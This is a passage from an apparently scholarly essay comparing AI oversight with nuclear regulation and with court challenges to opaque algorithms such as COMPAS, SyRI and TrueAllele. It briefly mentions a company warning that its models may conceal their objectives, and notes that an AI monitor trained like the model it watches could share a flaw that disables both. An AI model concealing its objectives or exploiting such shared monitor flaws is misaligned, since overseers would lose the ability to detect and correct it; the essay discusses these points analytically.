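The accord is evidence that opacity was not decisive, because it assumes that an outside auditor can assess whether a company's controls are working. An auditor who can do that under a voluntary agreement can also do it under a statute, with the same models and the same gaps in knowledge. The statute would add a duty to hire the auditor and a penalty for ignoring the findings, and Congress can enact both without any advance in interpretability.

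The government also did not simply defer to the developers as experts. On 30 November Altman and Brockman warned that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", and asked for binding limits. Anthropic asked for them too. The White House had rejected that kind of advice since September, but it left the same companies in charge of their own safety.

Opacity probably still matters indirectly. Senators who can't tell how dangerous a model is will find it harder to agree on how far a law should go, and legislators who oppose regulation for other reasons can point to the uncertainty. Officials also depend on the companies for much of what they know, as Weber would expect. Trump said he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the accord.

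The mechanism in Hakenes and Schnabel's model has had little chance to operate on frontier AI in the United States, because no official has to approve an AI model before its release. That would change if Congress gave an agency the power to block unsafe models. Its staff would have to judge long technical arguments from companies that pay far higher salaries, and some would be tempted to approve what they couldn't follow. Public claims that nobody understands these models might help them, since an official could admit to being confused without seeming to know less than anyone else. A company's detailed argument that its own model is safe would make that admission harder, because the company evidently thinks it understands the model.

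## Nuclear power: a regulator that promoted, and judges who deferred

Since the 1950s, commercial nuclear reactors in the United States have needed a federal licence to operate, so officials have had to decide whether to approve reactors whose worst accidents were too rare to study. For the first two decades, the agency that issued the licences also had the job of getting reactors built.

### One agency with two jobs

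Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. A 1954 law made commercial nuclear power possible. It required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over as regulator. Giving the AEC both jobs was convenient because most people who understood reactors already worked for it or its contractors.

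The historian Brian Balogh argues in *Chain Reaction* (1991) that these experts also created much of the demand. Electricity companies had cheap coal and little reason to take on a risky technology, so the AEC spent years persuading them. As long as the experts dealt mainly with one another, they settled their disagreements in private. As the programme grew, it drew in ecologists and public health specialists, who asked different questions and sometimes took their objections elsewhere. In Balogh's account, citizens gained influence over nuclear power once experts disagreed in public, because critics could then find experts of their own.

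In 1957, while urging companies to build reactors, the AEC made its own opacity claim, which in Humphreys's terms was a claim of essential opacity. A study for Congress had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the NRC's historian, recounts that the AEC called the probability "exceedingly low" but added that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

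Brookhaven National Laboratory updated the study in the mid-1960s and found that the damage could be worse, because reactors had become larger. One contractor's figures suggested that a major accident might happen as often as once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate put the risk so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless. The probability of an accident really was unknown, but the AEC also withheld its new estimate of the damage by not publishing the update and refusing requests for it, including one from a senator.

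By the early 1970s the AEC had lost an important environmental case in court, and opponents at hearings on emergency cooling had accused it of silencing its staff. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it. In October 1974 President Ford signed the law that split the AEC, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), the official historians of its two successors. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over promotion.

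### Weinberg's guardians

Alvin Weinberg, who directed the AEC's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought nuclear power needed more than a better regulator. In *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy* (1972), he wrote that nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered almost unlimited energy, and in return society would have to be more vigilant, and make its institutions last longer, than it was used to. Half of any quantity of plutonium remains after 24,000 years. Weinberg saw the "military priesthood" that guards nuclear weapons as a partial precedent for a permanent body of trained guardians.

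Weinberg did not think the guardians should decide whether to accept the bargain. In *Science and Trans-Science*, published the same year, he described questions that can be put in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One was the probability of a very rare reactor accident, which could be measured directly only by building about 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. He thought that scientists should say where their knowledge ended, and that the public had a right to join the debate beyond that point.

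The two proposals are hard to combine. Guardians who hold their posts for generations, and who alone know how the plants work, will have much influence over whether to build more. Weinberg's case is stronger for existing waste, which somebody must look after regardless of who wins elections.

### How the Reactor Safety Study arrived at one number

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability that it had said nobody would ever know. The study took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number, broke the unknown risk into pieces small enough to estimate:

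1. The analysts chose a first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe.
2. They drew an *event tree*, which branches according to whether each safety system then works or fails. Each path through the tree is one possible accident.
3. For each safety system they drew a *fault tree*, working backwards from the system's failure to the pumps, valves, maintenance errors and operator errors that could cause it. Records from industry gave failure rates for many of these.
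4. They multiplied the probabilities along each path, then added up all the paths that ended in a melted core.
5. They combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, in 140,000 combinations, to estimate deaths and damage.

In symbols, the fourth step is P = Σ *f*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, where *f*ᵢ is how often initial failure *i* happens in a year and *q*ᵢ is the chance that the safety systems then fail to protect the core. The result was one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. With 100 reactors, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

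Such a calculation can go wrong when it assumes that safety systems fail independently. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and either of two emergency pumps can save the core. If each pump fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million years. Now suppose that one time in 1,000 a single fire or maintenance error disables both pumps. The core then melts about once in 900,000 years, eleven times as often, although each pump is almost as reliable as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It had nearly happened at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, when a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables of several safety systems.

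The study's executive summary conceded that there was "no way of proving" that the analysts had thought of every important accident. It also left the question of what risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society", but its comparison of nuclear accidents with other dangers seemed to answer that question. It said that an accident killing 1,000 or more people at any of 100 plants was about as likely as a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American town. The comparison counted only people who died soon afterwards. A later table estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades.

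### What the reviewers found and the regulator withdrew

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, had misgivings about the summary, and the NRC appointed seven outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's method and criticised its execution. They could not tell whether its estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that it understated the uncertainty, which it put at roughly a factor of five either way. The analysts had too little data, had no good way to quantify common-cause failures, and sometimes used the wrong statistics. Lewis made the same distinction on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, saying that the study's analysts had "greatly understated the uncertainty in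 their conclusions".

Lewis and colleagues also called the study "inscrutable", because a reader could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end. This made proper outside review nearly impossible. The analysts had caused the problem themselves, and clearer writing could have removed it.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement accepting these findings. The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the critical review to everyone known to have received the original, and not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. The staff could still use the method to compare designs or decide which faults to study first.

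Ten weeks later, a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a combination of a minor fault, a valve that stuck open and operator mistakes. The study had found that small leaks, minor faults and human error contributed much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The analysts had identified the right weaknesses, even though their estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

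Experience has not settled whether the total was right. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply from the electricity industry's side, argued that the study probably overstated the risk and at worst understated it by a factor of less than four. American power reactors have since run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one melted core. If the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melted core would be 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 percent. If it were five times worse, the chance would be 71 percent. One melted core is unsurprising at either rate.

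### Judges at the frontiers of science

The NRC's predictions about nuclear waste reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that waste buried permanently in salt would release no radioactivity. It admitted that water might get in after an earthquake, a meteor strike or drilling, and it called the evidence for finding a suitable site "tentative but favorable". An appeals court struck down the rule because the rule kept this uncertainty from affecting any plant licensing decision.

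All eight justices who took part voted to uphold the rule. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave three reasons. The NRC had made the assumption only for licensing individual plants, and was separately studying where and how to bury waste. The assumption was one line in a table that deliberately overstated other releases. The NRC was also making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

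Under the third reason alone, judges would look least closely at the predictions that are hardest to check, and a regulator would gain from describing its subject as mysterious, as experts do in Callander's model. But the full opinion requires more than a prediction that is hard to check. The NRC had held long public proceedings and published its doubts, and nobody in the case seriously disputed that a leakproof store was the most likely outcome. O'Connor also wrote that Congress, the agencies, the states and ultimately the public should decide how far to rely on nuclear power. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, had complained that the agency was avoiding that larger question by putting its answer in a table of numbers. The United States still has no permanent store for waste from power plants.

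In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a different kind of deference. For 40 years, under a precedent called *Chevron*, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. While the Court was considering *Chevron*, Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" (quoted in Caputo, 2026). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo sees this change as part of an effort to move power to institutions that the public can understand and hold responsible.

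*Loper Bright* left deference on facts and predictions largely in place. In a 2025 case about the environmental review of a Utah railway, the Court repeated the words "most deferential" from *Baltimore Gas*.

Suppose Congress created an agency that could block AI models posing an "unreasonable risk" of cyberattack. A court would decide for itself whether a business that adapts someone else's model counts as its developer, because that depends on the meaning of the statute. It would mostly accept the agency's forecast of whether the model could break into a hospital's network, if the agency had explained its reasoning and disclosed its doubts. The word "unreasonable" falls between these two cases, because under *Loper Bright* Congress can use such words to give an agency discretion, and the court then checks that the agency stays within its limits.

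This deference would protect a lax agency as well as a strict one. If the agency relied on a developer's own figures to approve a dangerous model, judges would be as reluctant to side with people challenging the approval as with a company whose model the agency had blocked. Constitutional claims could weaken this deference. Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, argues that judges should defer less on science when an agency's action affects constitutional rights, and a developer might well argue that blocking a model restricts speech.

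Caputo proposes that, when agencies use AI in their own decisions, judges should defer to the agencies that have audited the system against set standards. If courts applied the same idea to an agency that evaluates other people's models, they would ask whether the agency had tested the model rather than assume it knows best.

### What officials missed at Windscale and on the Cumbrian hills

Judges who defer to an agency also accept its choice of which knowledge counts. Two studies by the British sociologist Brian Wynne, both set in Cumbria in north-west England, show what such a choice can leave out.

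In 1977 the judge Roger Parker held a 100-day public inquiry into a proposed plant at Windscale for reprocessing used nuclear fuel. In *Rationality and Ritual* (1982), Wynne, who took part as an objector, argued that Parker treated a political choice as a set of facts to discover. Many objectors doubted they could trust the nuclear industry and feared the plant would commit Britain to using plutonium for decades. The inquiry turned these worries into technical claims about matters such as the radiation dose from a given discharge, and found most of the claims mistaken. Parker recommended approval. His conclusion seemed to follow from the evidence alone, but it also rested on trust in the institutions that would run the plant.

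Wynne was not a neutral observer, and a judge who hears 100 days of evidence has to narrow the questions. But Parker's report could not settle the objectors' main question, because no measurement of radiation shows whether an organisation will behave well in 20 years.

The second study concerns the Cumbrian hills, where storms deposited radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Officials first said there would be no lasting problem. In June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected area, and expected to lift the ban after three weeks. But the last restrictions in Cumbria did not end until 2012. The forecast relied on knowledge of clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it out of plants. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, the caesium stayed available to plants, and the sheep kept eating it.

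Wynne interviewed the farmers and reported the results in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) and later work. Officials suggested keeping the lambs on cleaner grass in the valleys, but the farmers knew there was too little of it and that using it up would hurt them for years. To test a mineral meant to bind the caesium, scientists penned sheep on treated plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would not thrive in pens, which would spoil the results, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

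The farmers were better judges of sheep and grass than the officials, but they couldn't have measured caesium or explained its chemistry. Other scientists already knew how it behaved in peat. The officials' mistake was to apply a general result with great confidence in a place they did not know. Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from Windscale, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. They had watched officials play down that accident, so they had reason to doubt the new assurances.

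A nurse who uses an AI system to sort patients may similarly know that it performs badly on night shifts, when staff enter notes in a hurry. That knowledge would not help the nurse judge whether a new frontier model could design a virus.

### The regulator's independence in 2025 and 2026

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2014) wrote on its blog that separating "the regulator from the promoter" had let the United States lead in credible oversight. Since May 2025 the government has partly reversed that separation. President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the NRC's mission to "include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". It also orders staff cuts, an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors, and the smallest independent safety committee that the law allows. One stated reason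 for the order is the electricity that AI needs.

The order's complaint is reasonable. It notes that only two of the reactors approved since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and that other energy sources also do harm, for example by polluting the air. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Unlike the AEC, the NRC still doesn't build or fund reactors.

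The order goes further and declares that the usual model of radiation harm, in which no dose is completely safe, lacks "sound scientific basis". Weinberg had used almost the same question as an example of what science could not settle. He calculated that directly testing one very low dose would need 8 billion mice. Regulators have to choose an assumption anyway, and a president may prefer a less cautious one, but experiments have not shown which assumption is correct.

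In June 2025 Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson. A year later, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that presidents may dismiss the heads of multi-member agencies without cause. The dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). On the same day, the Court found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official a proper chance to contest her dismissal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

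The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency remains autonomous. He told a conference that regulators must license reactors faster because demand for power is soaring (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). In July, Democrats objected to a bill that would limit independent reviews of new reactors (Patteson 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). In September, the NRC proposed a broad revision of its licensing and oversight rules (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*).

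In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision and asked for every written dissent by NRC staff. These would show whether the agency's experts agree with the changes or whether their disagreements are again being kept private, as in the AEC's early years.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

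The American government now promotes AI as keenly as it once promoted reactors. CAISI, the office that tests frontier models, belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business. CAISI cannot refuse a licence, so it has less of a conflict of interest than the AEC, which both promoted and licensed reactors. If Congress gave CAISI the power to block models, it would have the same conflict.

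People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have less to work with than Rasmussen did. Engineers understood reactor physics well, including why fuel melts when cooling stops, but they could not predict how parts and people would fail in combination. A fault tree needs parts, such as pumps and valves, whose failure rates can be measured separately, and nobody can yet divide a language model into such parts. The method could still cover what surrounds a model, such as passwords, network permissions and human reviewers. It would also help analysts notice failures with a common cause. For example, if a company uses one AI model to watch another and trained both in the same way, a single flaw could disable both.

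Nuclear secrecy began with the bomb, and the state controlled it, so Congress could open the files by changing the law. AI companies, by contrast, keep most of their secrets to protect their business. Congress could compel disclosure, but it would be taking information from private owners, who can sue.

The most important difference between nuclear and AI regulation is who employs the experts. The AEC owned laboratories, and the NRC had its own staff studies of nuclear waste when the Supreme Court deferred to it. A new AI agency would depend on developers for much of its evidence, so a judge who deferred to the agency might in effect be deferring to the company. Around 1970 General Electric, which sold reactors, put the chance that an emergency shutdown would fail at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff had estimated it at about one in 1,000, and Stephen Hanauer, one of its technical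 advisers, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". An AI regulator could dispute a developer's figures in this way only if it had done its own tests.

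## When opacity is the answer given to a person harmed by a decision

A regulator that distrusts a company's figures can run its own tests, but someone who has lost a job or gone to prison partly because of a computer's score usually cannot, and has to ask whoever made the decision for reasons. If they are told that nobody can explain the score, or that nobody outside the company may see how it works, a court may have to decide whether that answer is good enough.

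### Accurate and inexplicable

In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) explain why the answer that a system is opaque can be hard to challenge. They use the title phrase for a way of talking about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. It presents the systems as magical and beyond current science, yet able to detect patterns that reveal who someone is or what they will do.

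A developer reports that its system beats people at some task and that nobody fully understands how. The system's accuracy gives organisations a reason to use it. If it does harm, the developer can say that nobody could have known it would. Someone the system has misjudged cannot point to the faulty step, and critics seem to be defending less accurate human judgment. The developer therefore gains power over people's lives without matching responsibility.

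One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reporter called one of its moves beautiful and its talents "rather mysterious". Campolo and Crawford answer that AlphaGo was doing mathematical optimization on a scale far beyond any human player, which is true. But some of the mystery was real, because this doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose that move.

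Campolo and Crawford's most serious example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford, who used photographs from a dating website to predict sexual orientation. The system was right 81 percent of the time for men and 71 percent for women, compared with 61 and 54 percent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski could not say exactly what the network had detected, but suggested that faces carry signs of hormone exposure before birth. Campolo and Crawford object that a correlation is no substitute for evidence of a biological mechanism. The study also included only white people, and its human judges were online workers. Most importantly, the accuracy figures do not show that anyone should judge sexuality from faces. That objection would hold even if researchers could explain every prediction, so explaining a system does not always answer the complaint against it.

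Campolo and Crawford interpret how people talk about AI, and do not show that any developer escaped liability by talking this way. Their theory fits a scoring tool sold on its accuracy better than it fits today's general-purpose models, whose makers publicise many of the models' failures. A company that warns investors that its models may conceal their objectives is not claiming that they are infallible. But a warning can also limit the company's responsibility, because if a user relies on a false answer, the company can reply that it told everyone to check.

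### Reasons for a sentence, a dismissal and an investigation

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision. The judge's reasons included a high score from COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica later examined. Loomis argued that he could not check the score because the developer, Northpointe, kept the formula as a trade secret.

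In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that appeared in the COMPAS report, and that the judge had not treated the score as decisive. It also told judges not to use scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Every report containing a score must now carry a warning to the judge that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups, not individuals, and that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders as too risky. The developer said he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

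Loomis could check the answers used to calculate his COMPAS score, but not the calculation itself. He could confirm that he had 12 arrests without knowing how much each one raised his score. He said COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared him with other men. Anyone with access to the formula could have settled this disagreement about how it used his sex.

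Secrecy was a much bigger obstacle to understanding COMPAS than complexity. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests performed as well as COMPAS. Wisconsin could also easily have learned more by testing the tool on its own population, which it had not done. Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Yet the court, which "needed all the help it could get", had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief.

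The decision formally stayed with the sentencing judge, who said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He had used the score to reinforce his view of Loomis's record. But COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so the score may have repeated evidence he had already counted. Even with a printed warning, a judge who cannot see the formula cannot tell how much of a score is new information.

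The Houston school district used a secret score in decisions about firing teachers. From 2011 to 2015 it rated many of them with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that compared how much a teacher's pupils progressed on tests with the state average. For some of that time, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017).

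SAS withheld its code from both the teachers and the district, and the district did not audit the scores. Complexity mattered too, since the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even with far more access to the code than any teacher would have had. The scores also depended on one another, so to correct one teacher's score, the district would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everybody, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

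In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas allowed teachers to pursue their claim that they had no fair way to contest a dismissal. The court relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them tested independently, and an appeals court had overturned the dismissals.

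Houston argued, much as Wisconsin had, that the score was only one factor. Judge Stephen Smith doubted this because the district had a target for removing teachers with low scores. He did not order SAS to reveal its code. He wrote that if a public agency makes important decisions with a secret algorithm that denies people a fair hearing, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This remedy puts the burden on the agency that chose to use the algorithm.

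Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the ratings were irrational, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district settled before trial. It agreed to restrict its use of the scores, consult a panel that included teachers, and pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs, according to the national teachers' union, the AFT. School officials again made the decisions about dismissal, and could no longer rely so heavily on a calculation they had never checked.

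The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for tax and benefit fraud. It compared records from up to 17 categories of personal data and flagged people whom officials might investigate. In *Court orders moratorium on black box AI that detects welfare fraud* (2020), The Next Web called it a "black box AI system". The government told the court that SyRI used a "simple decision tree". Each warning sign earned points, and the system flagged people whose total exceeded a threshold. But the government would not reveal the signs or the points, even to the judges, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection.

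The Hague District Court (2020) called this secrecy a deliberate choice and said it could not check whether the government's description was true. It accepted that fighting fraud could justify some intrusion into private life. But the government did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them, and a report could stay on file for two years. Officials had used SyRI only in districts they regarded as problem areas, and the court could not rule out bias against poor people or immigrants without seeing the model. It held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the court ordered the government to stop using the system.

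SyRI was opaque to the court only because the government kept its workings secret. Hiding how a fraud check works is a reasonable aim, and tax authorities keep some of their methods private too, but a confidential review by an independent expert might have protected the method and still let the judges learn whether it was fair.

### How DNA evidence became open to challenge

Forensic DNA had a better outcome, partly because defendants' experts got to see the data. The British geneticist Alec Jeffreys invented DNA profiling in 1984, and American courts began to accept it a few years later. Private laboratories did much of the early testing and reported matches with the odds that a random person would also match, often one in many millions. At first few defence lawyers knew enough to object, and many of the scientists who understood the technique testified for the prosecution.

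This changed with *People v. Castro* (1989). José Castro was accused of murdering a woman and her two-year-old daughter in New York. The laboratory Lifecodes reported that blood on his watch matched the woman's, and put the odds of a chance match at one in 189 million. The technique sorted pieces of DNA by length into bands on a film, and analysts compared their positions. The defence brought in geneticists, including Eric Lander, who found that Lifecodes had ignored extra bands and, contrary to its own measurement rule, judged some matches by eye. Experts for both sides then met without the lawyers and agreed that the data did not support the claim of a match.

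Judge Gerald Sheindlin broke the dispute into three questions: whether scientists accepted the theory, whether reliable techniques existed, and whether the laboratory had followed them in this case. He answered yes to the first two and no to the third, and excluded the match. Castro later pleaded guilty, so the badly run test may have pointed to the right person, but the case still established that a laboratory can get unreliable results from sound science.

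The next dispute was about the odds of a random match. Laboratories estimated how common each matching feature was and multiplied the figures together. If a suspect matches at four places in the DNA, and one person in 100 would match at each, the chance of a random match is one in 100 million. But if the real culprit comes from the suspect's own community, where one person in 20 would match at each place, the chance is one in 160,000, over 600 times higher. Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl raised this problem in *Science* in 1991, and other geneticists replied that the effect was usually small. A National Research Council committee proposed deliberately cautious odds in 1992. A second committee replaced them with a more modest correction in 1996, when there was more data.

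*Truth Machine* (2008), by Michael Lynch, Simon Cole, Ruth McNally and Kathleen Jordan, traces how challenges to DNA evidence led to standards. Laboratories adopted common protocols, proficiency tests and audits, and newer techniques produced results that were easier to compare. Lynch and his co-authors call the outcome "administrative objectivity". Courts came to trust DNA evidence largely because laboratories recorded how they had handled and tested each sample. Jurors did not need to understand molecular biology. Critics then began asking why fingerprint evidence, which courts had accepted for decades, did not meet the same standards.

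The book credits science only partly with ending the controversy. Participants also helped to end it by declaring it over, as Lander and an FBI scientist, Bruce Budowle, did in *Nature* in 1994. But defenders of DNA evidence in the 1980s were wrong to treat its critics as a threat, since the critics' objections are much of the reason it became so trustworthy.

### When software interprets the DNA

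The standards worked best for samples from one or two people. A gun that several people have handled may carry tiny amounts of DNA from each of them. The test may miss some genetic variants and pick up others from contamination, so an analyst often cannot tell how many people contributed. Probabilistic genotyping software models these errors and calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(test result | the defendant contributed) / P(test result | an unrelated person contributed instead)

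A ratio of 1,000 means that the result is 1,000 times as probable if the defendant contributed as it is if a stranger did.

The ratio can depend heavily on the program's assumptions. Suppose a sample from one person shows only variant A at a place in the DNA where the defendant has A and B. In the population, one in ten copies of this stretch of DNA is A, so 1 percent of people have two copies of A and 18 percent have one.

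| | If the test misses 10% of copies | If the test misses 1% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result from the defendant | 0.090 | 0.0099 |
| Chance of this result from a random person | 0.026 | 0.0118 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.4 | 0.84 |

The result counts slightly against the defendant with the higher error rate and slightly in the defendant's favour with the lower one. A real program combines many such calculations, so a mistake in the code could matter without anyone noticing it from the final number.

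In 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men shoot into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They chased and arrested Corey Pickett and another man. Analysts using conventional methods linked Pickett to a ski mask found along his path, but could not interpret the DNA on a revolver. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, whose program TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of the DNA. The defence asked to see the program's source code, and the trial judge refused.

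The state's appeals court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It ordered the company to give the defence the program's code and records of its testing and known faults, under an order protecting them from competitors. A defendant must first show a specific need. Judges should consider whether expert evidence supports the request, how precise the request is, and how they can protect the company's intellectual property. The defence's expert had already reviewed the code of two similar programs, so complexity was not the reason he couldn't check this one.

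Cybergenetics had studies supporting TrueAllele, but the company's co-founder had taken part in them. In 2016, a panel of presidential science advisers had recommended that independent researchers also check whether such software correctly carries out its stated method. The court found that nobody had done this for TrueAllele. Tests on samples from known people can show how often a program is right, while a code review may find a fault that appears only in unusual samples.

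The judges pointed to earlier reviews that had found errors in a breathalyser used in New Jersey and in FST, a program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions and later abandoned. They also mentioned STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. STRmix's makers complained in a statement, STRmix (2021), that some of the briefs in the case had misdescribed their software. In a later case, the State of New Jersey argued in a prosecution brief that courts had consistently found STRmix reliable and that a defence expert had exaggerated the errors. Prosecutors and software makers have an interest in saying so, but the FST example alone shows why independent review can matter.

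The ruling did not settle the question nationally. Forensic Magazine reported in *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* that courts in other states had protected TrueAllele's code as a trade secret. Within two weeks of the ruling, New Jersey prosecutors asked the court to reconsider it, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021).

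### Generative AI in court

A protective order would be less useful against a company that makes a large language model, because an expert could inspect the weights and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Courts have therefore had to decide cases without that explanation, and two rulings from 2025 reached opposite conclusions.

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. The summary falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. OpenAI argued, in effect, that nobody can prevent every false answer and that it had warned users to expect some. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings and what he already knew, and that Walters had suffered no loss.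 She also rejected the argument that releasing any model known to produce false statements is careless, reasoning that this would make a developer liable for every error no matter how much care it took.

The warnings helped protect OpenAI from responsibility, roughly as mystery protects developers in Campolo and Crawford's theory. But the ruling leaves room for other claims. In this case, the journalist soon realised that the accusation was false and never published it. Someone dismissed by an employer who believed such an answer would have a stronger case, particularly if OpenAI had ignored an inexpensive way to prevent the error.

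In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a copyright case over nine song lyrics, brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts, because their weights reflect what they have learned from all the training data together. It also said that users were responsible for the outputs, since they wrote the prompts. The court compared the outputs with the original lyrics and found that simple prompts produced texts too long and too similar to be a coincidence. It concluded from this, without tracing the models' calculations, that the models had memorised the lyrics, and it held OpenAI responsible.

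The two courts applied different law. Walters had to show that OpenAI was at fault, so it mattered what the company could have foreseen and prevented. GEMA mainly had to show that OpenAI had copied the lyrics without permission. Opacity is therefore most useful to a defendant when liability depends on what it knew or should have known. Some regulations do not allow complexity as an excuse.

### Are human decisions any clearer?

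Defenders of automated decisions reply that people can't fully explain their own judgments either. Campolo and Crawford concede that much human knowledge is hard to put into words. The Wisconsin Supreme Court defended risk scores on similar grounds, noting that officials often rely on intuition or habit to decide questions such as how long to supervise an offender. A secret score with a known error rate might well be fairer than a judge's intuition.

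In *Inscrutable processes*, the philosopher Marinus Ferreira argues that it is often reasonable to follow guidance one cannot understand. A child who stays away from a hot stove only because a parent said so is as safe as a child who understands burns. Patients follow doctors' advice without the training to assess it, and courts sometimes accept another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour, which lets people achieve more together than any of them could by working everything out alone.

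Ferreira assumes that the process works and recommends judging it by its results. That standard is sensible, but the people affected in the three cases about scores had no good way to apply it. Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population, Houston did not audit its scores, and the Dutch government would not show the court how it had validated SyRI. The comparison with doctors also works less well for someone contesting a decision than for someone following advice, because a patient can ignore the advice or see another doctor, and Loomis had no such choice about his sentence.

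People can also be questioned, as Ferreira accepts. A judge's stated reasons may leave out the real ones, but they commit the judge to a position that an appeals court can check against the record. A language model can produce reasons too, though they may not match what it computed. A biased judge affects the defendants in one courtroom, whereas a faulty score may affect everyone in a state in the same way. That makes the fault more harmful, but also easier to detect statistically if someone publishes the results.

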